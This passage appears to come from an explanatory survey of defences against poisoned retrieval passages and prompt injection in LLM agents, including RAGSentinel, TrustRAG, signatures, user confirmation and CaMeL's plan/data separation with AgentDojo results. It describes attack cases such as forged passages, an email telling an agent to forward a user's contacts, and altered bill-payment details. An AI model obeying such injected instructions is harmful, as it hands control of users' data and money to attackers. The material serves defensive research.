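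RAGSentinel measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model and removes the passages that lie far from the geometric median, a multidimensional version of the median. Quan and colleagues prove that it removes every forgery if most passages are genuine and the forgeries lie far enough from the genuine ones. They don't claim that every false passage lies that far away. With Mistral 7B, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31% when five of every ten passages were forged.

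RAGSentinel was rated strongest overall because it had the lowest attack success rate in most settings. In the tests in the table, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 3% of the time on Natural Questions and 6% on HotpotQA with RAGSentinel, compared with 9% and 19% with TrustRAG. But TrustRAG produced more correct answers on both datasets, with and without the attack. It is therefore the better choice for someone who just wants correct answers, though someone who fears targeted fraud may prefer RAGSentinel. TrustRAG also draws on what the model learned in training, so it should help less on topics the model doesn't know.

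Other recent methods depend on forgeries being few or of the same type. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several random subsets of three passages from the eight it retrieves and combines their internal representations. If one of the eight passages is forged, 62.5% of these subsets contain no forgery, but if two are forged, only 36% do. *ShieldRAG* (2026) kept a model at 85% to 87% accuracy on Natural Questions when an attacker planted five forgeries of the same type. When the attacker mixed types, accuracy fell to 77%.

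### Advice that is cheap to check

An agent can sometimes check a piece of advice directly instead of comparing sources by voting. When the check is fast and exact, the tradeoff almost disappears. The clearest example is *speculative decoding*, a technique for speeding up language models that Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google described in 2022.

A large model normally writes one token at a time, using a full pass through the model for each. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, which takes about as long as writing one token. In the simplest version, it keeps each guess that matches the token it would have chosen. At the first mismatch, it replaces that guess with its own choice and discards the rest.

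The text is exactly what the large model would have written alone, whatever the small model suggests. (When the large model picks tokens at random, it accepts a guess x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p and q are the probabilities that the large and small models give to x. If it rejects the guess, it draws a replacement in proportion to the amount by which p exceeds q. This also preserves the large model's distribution, as long as q is reported truthfully. The chance of accepting a guess is then 1 − TV, where TV compares p with q.)

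Only speed is at stake. If each guess is right with probability α and the small model makes k guesses at a time, one pass of the large model yields on average

**(1 − α^(k+1))/(1 − α)** tokens.

With four guesses and α = 0.8, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass, four guesses add 20% to the time, and the system generates text 2.8 times as fast as the large model alone. In the worst case, where a hostile small model always guesses wrong, each pass yields one token and the system runs at 83% of the large model's speed.

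Few agents have such a check. Nobody can establish that a pull request is secure by glancing at it, and tests miss things. But an imperfect check also helps a great deal. Suppose the agent that is right 70% of the time on its own runs tests on whatever request the adviser recommends. However hard the task is, 90% of bad requests and 5% of good ones fail the tests. If the recommended request fails, the agent merges its own choice.

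The model is right 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 98.5% of the time with good advice and 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time with bad advice. Without the tests, following the adviser improves accuracy only if more than 70% of advisers are honest. The tests lower that threshold to about 20%.

Like a small trusted sample, spot checks help because a few verified facts can show which of several accounts to believe. But a check protects only what it covers, so the 90% in this example would soon fall if an attacker knew the tests.

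### Signatures and questions to the user

An agent can't test some claims, such as the one in the refund email that the department head approved the payment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument applies as long as the agent has no other evidence. A digital signature from the department head would provide that evidence, since it is a form of provenance that nobody can forge without the signing key.

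A signature can show who sent a message but doesn't prove that the message is true. A head who has been fooled will sign a false approval, and a thief with the head's password can sign one too. The signature also has to cover the particular request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that when one message contained several requests, agents treated permission for one as permission for another in up to 65% of cases. An agent that sees a valid signature on an expense report might therefore also obey an unrelated instruction pasted into it. Software that ties each signature to a single action, amount and payee would prevent this.

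When a message has no signature, the agent can ask its user about it. The answer can completely resolve an ambiguous case, but people tire of questions. If a user approves 30% of requests without reading them, a forger still succeeds 30% of the time even if every forged message triggers a question. The question should show the original message and its sender, not just the agent's summary.

Asking may be most valuable in the first weeks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report that agents were more vulnerable to requests outside their remit when they had no history with the user showing what it was. A record of past answers supplies some of this history, but an attacker who can influence the early answers will shape what the agent later treats as normal.

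### Separating control from data

A designer can limit what any message can do instead of judging each message. The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It divides the agent's work between two language models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a planning model writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and can't influence that plan.

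Suppose a user asks the agent to find a supplier's latest quote and email the price to Anna. The planning model receives only this request and writes a plan to find the message, extract the price and send it to Anna. The quarantined model then reads the message and returns a price. If the message also contains an instruction to forward the user's contacts to a stranger, the agent doesn't follow it because the plan has no such step.

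A false price would still go out in the planned email, and in other tasks a false value could do more harm. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the meeting notes, an attacker who edits the notes can change the address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value with where it came from and who may read it. Ordinary code checks the tags before each tool call. A rule might forbid sending a confidential report to an address that came from an untrusted document.

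Researchers usually measure how much these methods reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while some tool outputs contain injected instructions. The findings differ a good deal. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls CaMeL's reduction in completed tasks "comparatively modest". *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran the system with its tag-checking rules switched off and on. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against an agent built on the model MiMo-v2.5. Switching them on stopped every attack, but the number of completed tasks fell sharply.

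The rules matter even for the plan itself. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, with one branch for each tool. This gave the file's author control of the agent, and without the rules, two attacks succeeded this way.

*AutoDojo* (2026) compared CaMeL and other defences on several models. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, and a fixed set of attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time. One of the defences cut attack success to 0.3%, but it also cut task completion without attacks to 28.1%. Under attack, the agent completed 30.8% of tasks with the defence and 40.1% without it. The defence stopped nearly all the attacks but reduced task completion more than the attacks did.

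A loss this large isn't inevitable. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports that a system called Randori had near-perfect security and completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. This is consistent with the two-world inequality, because when the user's own request settles which actions are appropriate, the agent has trusted information that separates good instructions from bad. A well-built system can use that information with little loss of usefulness. Some of CaMeL's losses may also come from planning models that write poor programs, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that these losses will shrink as models improve.

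Defences of this type can still fail when the user delegates a decision to a document that an attacker has altered. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill using the details in a document, and an attacker may have changed those details. Because the user did ask the agent to rely on the document, a rule that blocks this payment also blocks payment of every genuine bill. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and such cases mark a limit of defences that track where information came from. The agent could check the account number against last year's bill or telephone the supplier, but it can do neither if the supplier is new and has no published phone number.
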